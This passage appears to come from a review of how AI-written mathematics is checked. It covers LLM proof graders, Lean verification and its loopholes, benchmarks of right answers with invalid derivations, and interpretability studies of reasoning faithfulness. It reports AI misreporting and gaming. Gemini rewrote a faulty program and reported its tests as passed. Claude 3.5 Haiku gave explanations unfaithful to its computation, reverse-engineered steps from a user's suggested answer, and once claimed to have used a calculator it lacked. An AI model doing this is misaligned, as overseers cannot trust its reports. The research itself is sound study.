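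*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such graders agree with people. It used 272 proof problems in ten subjects, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs in total, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution.

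Seven models served as judges, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had also written solutions. They graded the same proofs under two marking schemes. One allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial. The other followed the standards of a particular course and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The human experts used only the specialist scheme.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%, which looks like good agreement, but much of it comes from errors that cancel out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. For 1,000 proofs, of which the experts would pass 677, these rates work out as follows:

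| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Flawed share of passed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 27% |

By the experts' standard, about 32% of all the proofs were flawed. The share was roughly half that among proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, but only slightly lower than 32% among those that Llama 4 Maverick passed.

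"Flawed" here covers every proof that the experts scored below 0.9, including some that were nearly right, so some of the disagreement is about how much a gap matters. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may grade better.

The judges' errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower, probably because the experts accepted familiar steps in standard integrals that the model marked down for not being written out. Two of the judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

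More detailed instructions made little difference. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 under the specialist scheme and 0.67 under the course scheme. The experts were not using the course scheme's stricter rules, so the correlation should have fallen more if the model had enforced them. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model relied mostly on its own standard of rigour.

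*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a small test for graders of research-level proofs from the referees' reports on the June problems. It contains 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 known errors. A grader that rejected every proof would be right about 13 of the 16, so graders have to be scored on whether they find the actual errors. With only three correct proofs, the test gives little evidence of how often a grader rejects correct work.

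Some automatic grading does not examine the proof. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a second model compared a system's results on the October problems with the published answers. The paper states that these grades are not proof reviews. They are closer to an answer check, so a system could pass with a bad proof of the right theorem.

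### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean replaces the grader's judgement with a mechanical check. Lean represents a statement as a type, a kind of precise specification, and a proof as an object that must meet it. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to check whether the object meets the specification.

People and models usually write commands called tactics instead of writing these objects directly. A tactic might tell Lean to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and Lean then runs programs that construct the object. Those programs may contain bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in a tactic normally leads to a rejected proof rather than an accepted false theorem.

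Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps that an author has not yet proved. Lean treats such a step as done, checks the rest and prints a warning. This lets an author test the outline of a proof before filling in the details, but it also lets a file compile with some or all of its proof missing.

"Sorry" uses a special axiom from which any statement follows. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, and this list shows the use of "sorry" even in a lemma in another file. It also shows whether a person or an AI has added an axiom that assumes what the proof was meant to establish.

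The kernel itself could have a bug. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that Agda, another proof assistant, had 74 resolved and 9 open reports of ways to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. One commenter on the post knew of no holes in Lean's kernel but worried that Lean lets a file run arbitrary code while compiling. Another pointed to a newer Lean tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Such weaknesses matter more when training rewards a model for getting a proof accepted.

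### When the formal statement is wrong

A more common danger is a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

A small mistake in formalising a hard problem can make it trivial. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime". Then p = 0 works for every N, because zero is never greater than a natural number, and an implication with a false condition is automatically true. Lean would accept a one-line proof using p = 0, but it wouldn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

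Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Its natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is defined to be 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

Silent reformulation also happens with software. The forum post describes a test in which an early version of Gemini had to write checks for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the checks on the corrected version and reported that they had passed. A formal proof about a rewritten program would have the same defect.

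*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models fix software and prove the fixes correct, automatically rejects some empty proofs. It checks for specifications weakened until they require nothing, placeholders used instead of proofs, and conditions that no input can meet. A proof that passes these checks may still rely on a specification that doesn't match the original request.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it can still be hard because a statement may depend on many definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When the paper was written, a few days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original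 problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with a condensed summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders therefore had almost no information about how the model found most of the results with Lean proofs, but they did not need that information to check the steps.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready a day after the models found the proof, and OpenAI published it alongside the ordinary version. To check the Lean version, a mathematician runs Lean on the file, looks at the list of axioms, and compares the formal statement with the conjecture. Lean's result would be the same whether the model guessed the key idea, found it by trying thousands of alternatives, or recalled it from a paper.

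## How often a right answer comes with an invalid derivation

Lean can check a formal proof in seconds, but models write most derivations in ordinary prose, which a person has to check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using school problems so regular that a program can check the steps and the final answer separately.

### The manatee problem

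The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. One of them gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, a whole number from 0 to 22.

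| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 · 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are a distraction. The problem never defines the last two quantities, so the solver has to infer that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the marsh total is the number of manatees times the number of organs per manatee.

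The generator stores these relationships as a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. It also measures difficulty by the number of operations a solution needs, which is five in this case.

The program splits a trace into steps and makes four checks. The trace must define every name before using it in a calculation. Each step must use exactly the inputs prescribed by the dependency graph. The arithmetic must be right modulo 23, and the trace must end with the requested quantity. Writing 21 · 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Adding the number of ilea to the number of manatees per marsh, instead of to the number of salivary glands, would fail the dependency check, even though there are 21 manatees per marsh and 21 salivary glands.

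These checks come close to testing validity, but they can be too strict. A human grader might accept that substitution, because the problem says that a manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The checks can also be too lenient, because they test which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed every check, but its answer was 22 instead of 20.

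### Longer problems, more invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on iGSM problems with at most 15 operations. The model had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Every training example included a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. The researchers tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several levels, including problems longer than any in its training data.

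| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of correct answers | Invalid traces that fail only when compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 19 (95.0%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 200 (78.1%) |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% | 251 (63.2%) |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% | 328 (55.1%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 384 (51.2%) |

At 23 operations, the model gave a correct answer to 58.0% of the problems, and both a correct answer and a valid trace to 39.7%. The probability that a trace is valid, given that the answer is correct, is therefore:

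39.7% / 58.0% ≈ 68%

A correct answer is still useful evidence that the trace is valid. At this level, 68% of traces with a correct answer were valid, compared with 6% of those with a wrong answer and 42% of all traces. At 15 operations, 99.5% of traces with a correct answer were valid, so someone who had tested the model only on familiar problems would have had good reason to trust its traces, but would have been wrong to trust the longer ones.

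The last column counts the traces that look right until someone compares them with the problem. These traces define every name before using it and contain no false sums, but some step uses the wrong quantity or, more rarely, one that the problem doesn't mention. Most of the other invalid traces were malformed, for example because they used an undefined symbol. None of the invalid traces behind correct answers failed because of an arithmetic error.

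At 23 operations, 377 correct answers came with a trace whose main fault was a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the wrong inputs happened to give the right value. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. One such trace multiplied a cheetah's number of mitral valves by the number of cells in a different organ, but the cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was still zero.

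In 20 traces, the wrong value did reach the final calculation, but the answer was still right. One problem defined a first quantity as 5 more than a second and asked for 9 times their difference. The model got the second quantity wrong, but the difference was still 5, so the answer was 9 · 5 = 45, or 22 modulo 23. In the remaining four traces, the model never used the wrong value again.

Arithmetic modulo 23 makes it easier for a derivation with an error to reach the right answer. With only 23 possible values, two unrelated quantities often agree by chance. Multiplying by zero also gives zero, which makes zeros so common that always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In ordinary arithmetic, errors would probably lead to wrong answers more often.

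When the researchers repeated the training, the second model answered only 47.3% of the 23-operation problems correctly, but 68% of its correct answers again had valid traces. Doubling the length of training raised that share to 71%. However, the team that created iGSM had reported correct answers with valid traces on 76.8% of problems at this level, almost twice the 39.7% that Puduppully and colleagues found with the same recipe. A better-trained model might well produce fewer invalid traces.

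### Training on spoiled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately spoiled traces. For one model, they kept each problem and its correct answer but replaced the trace with one from an unrelated problem. On a test problem about how many bones a shark has, this model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, with each line coming to 0, and then correctly answered 11.

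For other models, they scrambled the words and symbols in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. At the 30% setting, the manatee trace would begin with a jumble of its first two steps, followed by three readable ones. Another model learned to answer without any trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
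|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of steps scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of steps scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The model with unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. Its traces contained nothing about the problem, so it must have worked out these answers internally. It did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace, and on long problems it did hardly better than always answering 0.

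The scrambled traces did help. At 15 operations, the model with 30% scrambling got three times as many answers right as the model with no trace, although none of its traces passed the checks. They failed because the start was scrambled, but the later steps were still readable, so the result doesn't show that a completely meaningless trace would help. When the researchers scrambled whole traces, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 4.8%.

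Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether leaving out unnecessary steps is a sign of planning. The model trained on valid traces almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. The paper that introduced iGSM had taken this behavior as evidence that the model worked out in advance what the question required, but the training traces also left out unneeded quantities. When they trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on valid traces.

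Another test left the text of each problem unchanged but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, the new question might be how many salivary glands each manatee has, which makes the organ totals unnecessary. The original model sometimes calculated such totals anyway. On problems with many irrelevant facts, 9.6% of its correct answers included unnecessary steps, up from 1.3%, and nearly all of these steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model had partly learned which quantities the questions in its training data were usually about.

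Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models and synthetic problems to the most capable systems. They also didn't measure faithfulness, so a model that wrote an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

### Competition problems

Large models write free-form mathematics, so most evidence about them comes from human graders. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded more than 5,000 proofs by six models. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it.

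One part of the corpus directly tests how often a correct answer comes with a valid derivation, using 112 competition problems with a definite final answer. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers, generating new ones where necessary, and the judges then decided whether each solution was also a correct proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores on final answers. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. They also report that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but don't make clear whether this is a share of all problems or only of those with a correct answer. Depending on which they mean, roughly 30% to 40% of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof.

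Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a larger gap with a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience examined the reasoning, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different people. For the 146 problems with a final answer, the results were:

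| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

The models therefore answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. (The text of the paper describes 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but its table gives that number as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.)

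The annotators also recorded the main error in each flawed solution, including failed proofs. Logical fallacies accounted for 59.8% of these errors and guessing for 34.1%. "Guessing" included relying on a pattern from a few examples. This can yield the answer to an IMO problem without a proof that the pattern continues, which is often the hard part.

### Engineering problems

In engineering, the errors behind correct answers are mostly small. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 program templates to generate exam-style problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor, along with every intermediate value. The current version tests eleven models, most from 2026, on 2,250 problems each.

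A program recalculates the arithmetic that a model displays. It would flag 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, for example, because the result should be 0.95263. The program flagged at least one error in 0.6% of correct answers by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 23.2% of those by Qwen3-235B-2507, with the other models in between. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed 171. Qwen3-235B-2507 displayed about three times as many calculations per response and so had more chances to make an error, which makes the comparison between models less informative.

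In a separate study, 15 engineers checked every step of 300 responses by five other models. They found 178 incorrect steps in responses with correct answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips. Their judgment of whether the reasoning was sound almost always matched whether the final answer was correct. An engineering answer is typically a measured quantity with several digits, so a model that chooses the wrong formula is unlikely to reach it by luck. The answer check also allows for rounding, so a slip in the fourth digit can go unnoticed.

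The arithmetic program and a model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the engineers had marked in solutions with correct answers. Gull and colleagues also inserted 60 misstated rules into otherwise correct solutions without changing any numbers. The arithmetic program caught none of them, and the best of four model judges caught about a third. A low rate of errors flagged by automatic checks is therefore weak evidence that a model's derivations are valid.

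### Proofs of a given conclusion

A model can also be given the right conclusion and still fail to derive it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and asked for a proof in a simple formal language. The problems used only propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", so specialist knowledge hardly mattered. A program checked each proof and reported its first serious error.

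One problem asks for a proof of "A and C" from four premises:

1. If B and C are both true or both false, then C is true, and so is "B or not A".
2. If B, then A.
3. If A, then both B and C.
4. If A, then B. Also, either C is false or A is true.

If A is false, then B is false by premise 2 and C is false by premise 4. Since B and C are both false, premise 1 implies that C is true, which is a contradiction. So A is true, and C follows from premise 3.

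GPT-5 instead tried to derive A from the second half of premise 4 by considering its two cases. In the case where C is false, it asserted A without establishing it. The problem guaranteed that the conclusion was true, but the proof was invalid.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate the rate of logical errors at 4.0% per line of proof for GPT-5 and 0.9% for GPT-5.2. If errors occurred independently, a 50-line proof would have no logical errors about 13% of the time at GPT-5's rate and 64% of the time at GPT-5.2's.

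Many failures had more to do with the rules of the language than with logic. For example, one model correctly inferred C from "A and C", but used the rule for extracting the left half instead of the right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore also used a more forgiving checker that overlooks common slips of this kind. On the simplest proof-writing task, only three models reached 80% under the strict checker, while several scored nearly perfectly under the forgiving one.

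### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

The low proof scores of 2025 no longer describe current models. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The 25% mentioned earlier came from a later model. Dekoninck and colleagues cite another early test in which no model exceeded 5% on problems shortlisted for the IMO. In their own corpus, o4-mini solved almost 20% of such problems.

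By spring 2026, the best models wrote olympiad proofs about as reliably as they gave final answers:

| Model | Average on final-answer competitions | Proofs on the 2026 USAMO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The columns cover different problems, so the gap between them does not measure how often a correct answer has an invalid derivation. The final-answer average includes problems chosen because earlier models had failed them, and the USAMO has only six problems. Even so, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs.

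The official jury of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates gave a DeepSeek system 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. Research problems remain harder, and GPT-6 Astra failed three of the ten in First Proof's October round.

### Why the rates differ

A simple calculation explains much of the variation between these studies. Suppose that a model gives a correct answer with a valid derivation on a share v of the problems. On the rest, it still gives a correct answer with probability g, by luck, guessing or an error that does no harm. The share of correct answers with an invalid derivation is then:

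(1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g)

| Share solved validly (v) | g = 1% | g = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 73% |

Harder problems lower v. In the iGSM study, v fell from 98.3% at 15 operations to 39.7% at 23, while g stayed between 27% and 31% at every level in the results table. Flawed traces were about as likely to reach the right answer on longer problems, but there were more of them, so they produced a larger share of the correct answers. On the IMO problems in MathOlympiadEval, v was zero, so every correct answer had to come from flawed reasoning. The same calculation suggests that the share of correct answers with invalid derivations should fall on any given test as models improve, and rise again when they move on to harder problems.

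The value of g depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answered 13 of the 31 IMO problems correctly but produced no sound solutions, so g is 42%.

Strict grading raises g as well, because it counts more of the nearly correct solutions as flawed, and these usually end in the correct answer. On the Chinese olympiad problems in MathOlympiadEval, 24 of the 31 solutions with unsound reasoning (77%) had a correct answer. Some of these were guesses, but others may have contained gaps that a more lenient grader would have accepted. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus had instructions to tolerate minor omissions, which may partly explain the lower rates they found, although they also graded different models on different problems.

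Grading errors matter most when nearly all the derivations are valid. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. They would then reject about 5% of proofs even if all were valid, so most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured rate of 8% could be grading error. If judges are as likely to accept an invalid proof as to reject a valid one, the true rate would be between 3% and 4%. The same correction would lower o3's measured rate only from 30% to about 28%.

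Model graders can make larger errors. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs for the 2026 USAMO a score of 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. GPT-5.4 gave them 47.0%, the same as the score after human review.

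## Faithfulness: whether the written steps are the computation performed

A derivation can satisfy every grader even if the model didn't use it to find the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is sound, and many people would use it. But the researchers found that the network had done a different calculation, which involved no carrying.

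Written steps can be faithful to a computation in two ways, because they can describe it or take part in it.

### Describing a computation and taking part in it

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its explanation after its answer, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. An explanation written afterwards is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that took place inside the network.

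Steps written before the answer can affect it, because each number the model writes becomes an input to everything that follows. In the manatee problem, a model that has written that each marsh has 21 manatees can reuse the 21 later instead of working it out again. Such steps are faithful if the model uses them the way the text suggests, which here means using the written 21 in the final multiplication.

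The written steps may accurately describe the model's computation without affecting the answer. A model may also rely on a number it has written even though the text is wrong about where that number came from.

### Two definitions on a three-step chain

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give exact definitions for a very simple kind of reasoning. They trained small networks on chains of three expressions, e₁ → e₂ → e₃, such as:

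2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Here e₁ is the problem, e₂ is the only written reasoning step, and e₃ is the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. Let f₁ be the correct rule for getting from e₁ to e₂, which is to do the multiplication, and let f₂ be the correct rule for getting from e₂ to e₃. Applying f₁ and then f₂ gives a rule f that goes directly from the problem to the answer.

Under one definition, reasoning is faithful if the model writes both the correct step and the correct answer for every problem. This tests soundness and correctness rather than faithfulness, because it depends only on the text. Wang and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a model that calculates 18 − 19 (mod 97) from one that gets the answer, 96, directly from the problem and writes "18 − 19" as an explanation.

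Their stronger definition requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the written step, for example from 18 − 19 to 40 − 19, and lets the model continue:

| Type of reasoning | What determines the answer | Answer after "40 − 19" |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | f₂(e₂), whatever the problem was | 21 |
| Skip-step | f(e₁), whatever the written step is | 96 |

A model is perfectly faithful in this sense if its reasoning is stepwise for every combination of problem and written step, and it writes the correct step for every problem. Any model that meets this standard also meets the weaker one.

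Requiring a correct step mixes faithfulness with correctness. Suppose a model always calculated 2 × 9 as 17, wrote 17 − 19 and used that to get 95. It would not meet the definition, although its text would record exactly what it had done. If faithfulness means only that the derivation reflects the computation, this model is faithful even though its arithmetic is wrong.

Wang and colleagues measured how far a real model is from perfectly stepwise or perfectly skip-step reasoning by replacing the number in the written step with a random one and counting how often the model's most likely answer stayed the same. A perfectly stepwise model would keep its answer about 1% of the time, when the random number happened to be the original, while a perfectly skip-step model would always keep it.

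### How the networks learned to skip steps

In error-free training data, the problem and the written step always lead to the same answer, so a network could learn to use either. The networks in the study learned to use the written step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work equally well. Using the written step takes one subtraction, which is simpler than a multiplication followed by a subtraction. To test this, they used longer problems of the form (a + b) × c − d, which made it harder to get the answer without the written step. It then took more errors in the written steps for the networks to start ignoring them.

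The researchers introduced these errors by changing numbers in some of the training chains without changing the final answer. If 10% of the written steps contain a random number but only 1% of the problems do, a network will make fewer mistakes by ignoring the written step and relying on the problem. At low error rates, the networks kept using the written step even when skipping it would have been slightly more accurate. Above a threshold, which depended on how many of the problems were also corrupted, they increasingly ignored it.

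At the 10% and 1% rates, a single network went through several stages during training. It learned the format of the chains and then reasoned stepwise. It then entered a mixed stage, in which it answered normally if the problem and the written step agreed but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers if they conflicted. Finally, it switched to skip-step reasoning. When both error rates were 10%, the network stayed in the mixed stage. Wang and colleagues describe this stage as a form of implicit self-verification, because the network must somehow compare the two expressions to react to a conflict.

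Skipping the written step made the network more accurate on this data, so training for accuracy made it less faithful. Wang and colleagues suggest that prolonged training on imperfect reasoning traces could have the same effect on large models. Their evidence comes from three-layer networks that learned to continue chains with one intermediate step, and they did not test outcome rewards.

### Tracing a sum through the network

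Wang and colleagues could infer how their networks reasoned by editing one number. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. These graphs are diagrams of the internal steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its main applications.

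Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the original's layers of neurons using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

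For a given prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the feature's activity by the strength of the connection. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the weak ones and group similar features. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original network, which they test by suppressing a group of features in that network and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

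The graph for 36 + 59 shows several calculations running in parallel. Some features estimate the sum at roughly 92. Others use only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The network then combines these results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the output to 98, as if the network had added 9 to 9, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing "ends in 9" did not fit this pattern, since it gave 91 when adding 6 to 6 would have suggested 92. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. In column addition, by contrast, the tens digit depends on the ones digits through the carry.

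The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no visible sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, which can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also traced the answer in the conversation where the model went on to explain itself, and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed as training improved its predictions. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the method. The model may have had no access to its own method, which would make the explanation a confabulation rather than a lie.

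### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a problem in which the model wrote its steps before the answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said in the prompt that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4, but the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.

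According to the attribution graph, the model got 0.8 by, in effect, dividing the suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps consistently led to the new suggestion.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem showed the model working out that the square root of 64 is 8. The model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. In another version of the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers caution that their method could have missed one.

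The model may well have used the written 0.8 to get its final answer. If an experimenter had changed it to 0.6, the model might have answered 3, and it would have looked as if it were reasoning step by step. But the text misrepresents the previous step, because the 0.8 did not come from the cosine.

Changing the user's suggestion would reveal that the model worked backwards, even when checking the intermediate value would not. If the user had suggested 3.776, for example, the model would have divided by 5 to get 0.755, which is the right cosine to three decimal places, and every number in the derivation would have been right.

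### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

The second network is an imperfect imitation of the original. In a smaller test model, the best imitation matched the original's next-token prediction on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add corrections that make the two match exactly on the prompt under study. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no explanation of their own. When a request for malware was written in oddly capitalised and scrambled words, almost every node in the part of the graph for the scrambled words was an error node.

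The imitation could match the original network's outputs perfectly and still work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed a feature, the imitation predicted the effects one layer later reasonably well, but did much worse over many layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. They show which information moved but not why. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose from three options the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but it didn't show how the network recognised 1945 as the right year.

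Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They still found they had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts alone. For example, they mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. A mechanism that appears in a graph and survives intervention tests is therefore much better evidence than a mechanism's absence from a graph.

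Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A newer method, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to describe a network's internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so researchers also have to check them against other evidence.

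### Addition on circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used different methods to study addition in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August.

To find the month six months after August, the network treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, although it represents the months as points on one. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

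The network represents the numbers themselves on several circles at once. A number's position on each circle corresponds to its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, the network solves a separate small addition problem on each circle:

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
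| Remainder after division by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after division by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after division by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Remainder after division by 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Remainder after division by 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The three smallest circles show only that the sum ends in 4. The larger ones distinguish 14 from 4 and 24, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on them, so the small circles probably help to tell neighbours apart. Switching off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

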